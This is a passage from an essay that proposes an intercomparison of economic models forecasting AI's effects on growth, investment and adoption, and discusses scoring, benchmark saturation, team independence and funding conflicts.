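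The organizers would give both teams the scenario in words and let them choose any settings the protocol doesn't fix. GATE's users, for example, can switch on an "R&D wedge", which lowers investment in chip research because some of the benefits go to other companies. In Epoch AI's example, it cuts that investment by a fifth. Two teams could follow the same scenario and get different results because only one used this option. Two teams give only a crude estimate of the team effect, so three or four would be better if the organizers can find them.

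### What to score within two years

Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. They cite an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and skilled forecasters both underestimated progress, and some actual scores were far into the upper tail of their forecast distributions. By the second year the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the skilled forecasters still underestimated progress. Scoring forecasts can therefore reveal a shared bias within a year or two, though not everyone corrects it.

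The yardsticks for an AI comparison have different weaknesses.

| Yardstick | Main weakness | Likely to saturate? |
|---|---|---|
| Score on one benchmark | The answers may be in the training data | Yes, often within two years |
| Time horizon | Few very long tasks | Yes, unless testers keep adding longer tasks |
| Index of many benchmarks | Changes when the set of tests changes | More slowly, if harder tests replace old ones |
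| AI investment | Companies may build too much | No |
| Share of businesses using AI | Counts light and heavy use equally | Yes, as it approaches 100% |
| Productivity | Other economic shocks affect it too | No |

A benchmark saturates when the best systems score close to the maximum, after which it can't measure further progress. Sarma and colleagues favor tests that get new questions every month and tests whose questions are kept under strict access controls, but they expect any fixed test to lose its value eventually. Organizers should therefore choose in advance a replacement for each test and a rule for connecting the old scores to the new ones.

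Investment figures can't saturate, but they are easy to misread. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* discusses a model in which AI companies' spending implies a 170% productivity boost. That estimate is too high if the companies are overbuilding, perhaps to shut out competitors. Actual investment is therefore a good test of models that predict investment, such as GATE, but a poor test of forecasts of how productive AI will be.

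For business adoption, the organizers should ask both whether firms use AI and how much of their work they do with it. Otherwise, a firm where one employee drafts emails with AI would count as much as one that has automated its accounting.

Productivity is the most relevant measure but will take the longest to become informative. Korinek and colleagues find that their scenarios hardly diverge before 2028, and their modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030, which is smaller than ordinary fluctuations in US growth. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says the next year or two will show how quickly capabilities, adoption and productivity advance. Anthropic's economists add that other economic shocks could obscure the early signs.

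The scenarios won't come true exactly, so organizers should also keep a frozen copy of each model. A year later, they can enter the actual growth of computing power, rerun the old code and score the result. The COVID-19 hub's evaluators recommended this test but couldn't run it. Teams that keep their code private would have to rerun it themselves and let the organizers check that its hash hasn't changed. Organizers should also compare each model with a naive baseline, such as a forecast that continues last year's trend.

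### Objections and remaining problems

There may be too few independent teams for a useful comparison. The newest model, the Korinek model, adds to the overlap between the existing ones. Its co-author Chad Jones also helped build the automation model that Davidson used, and its acknowledgments include Acemoglu and Cunningham. Related models are still good enough for tracing disagreements, and may be easier to compare because they differ in fewer places, but they are much less useful for finding errors they share.

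More varied teams would help, and Sarma and colleagues suggest recruiting econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology. In *Towards an open model intercomparison platform for integrated assessment models scenarios*, Fujimori, Krey and colleagues (2025) propose opening climate-policy comparisons to every team with a suitable model, though they expect problems with staffing, funding and uneven model quality. An AI comparison would probably have the same problems, so this objection remains largely unanswered.

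The speed of AI progress is easier to deal with. Sarma and colleagues note that four leading AI companies released major new models within 25 days in late 2025. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, needed two updates before its next full edition. An intercomparison could run a new round every three months, keeping the same scenarios and updating the inputs. The COVID-19 hub has shown that teams can finish a round within weeks. Findings about mechanisms should also last longer than forecast dates. A new AI system might bring the milestone a year closer without changing how much computing power researchers need for experiments. But if the shortest timelines are right, no schedule will be fast enough, and the RAND researchers concede that events would then overtake most of what they propose.

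Short-term scores only partly make up for the lack of long-run outcomes. Two models could predict the same investment and adoption until 2028, then differ by ten percentage points in annual growth because only one assumes that people will always do some tasks. Their scores up to 2028 would give no reason to believe one over the other. Economists could also test their models on earlier technologies, such as electricity or computers, but people who expect explosive growth will reply that those never automated research. The comparison can show why the models disagree about growth in the 2030s, but not which one is right.

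Funding is a problem because many of the people who build these models have a stake in the results. The Anthropic Institute published the Korinek paper, though its authors say the views are their own. Excluding teams with a stake would remove some of the most detailed models and make data harder to get, since AI companies are best placed to know how much AI speeds up their research. A better rule is to let these teams submit on the same terms as everyone else, while people who take no money from AI companies write the scenarios, keep the sealed files and do the scoring. An outside team can rerun a company's model if the code is public, but it can't check the company's private data, so the company could still release only the figures that suit it.

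Averaging the long-run results would give a handful of related models more authority than they deserve. The organizers should publish every team's result for each scenario, mark the models that share ancestry, and combine results only for near-term quantities that they will score. Journalists can still average the published results. Officials who need to prepare for several futures can work from the four scenarios, which fits RAND's advice to use forecasts for planning rather than as point estimates.

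Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes how the two groups have stayed far apart even when they had an incentive to find common ground, perhaps because of their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI. A comparison can't remove such a difference, but it can show where it affects the forecasts. For each scenario, a team should report its model's result and what its members expect. These can differ widely, as they do for GATE's lead author. When a team accepts the inputs and equations but not the result, it should explain why, because the reason may be a mechanism that the model should include.
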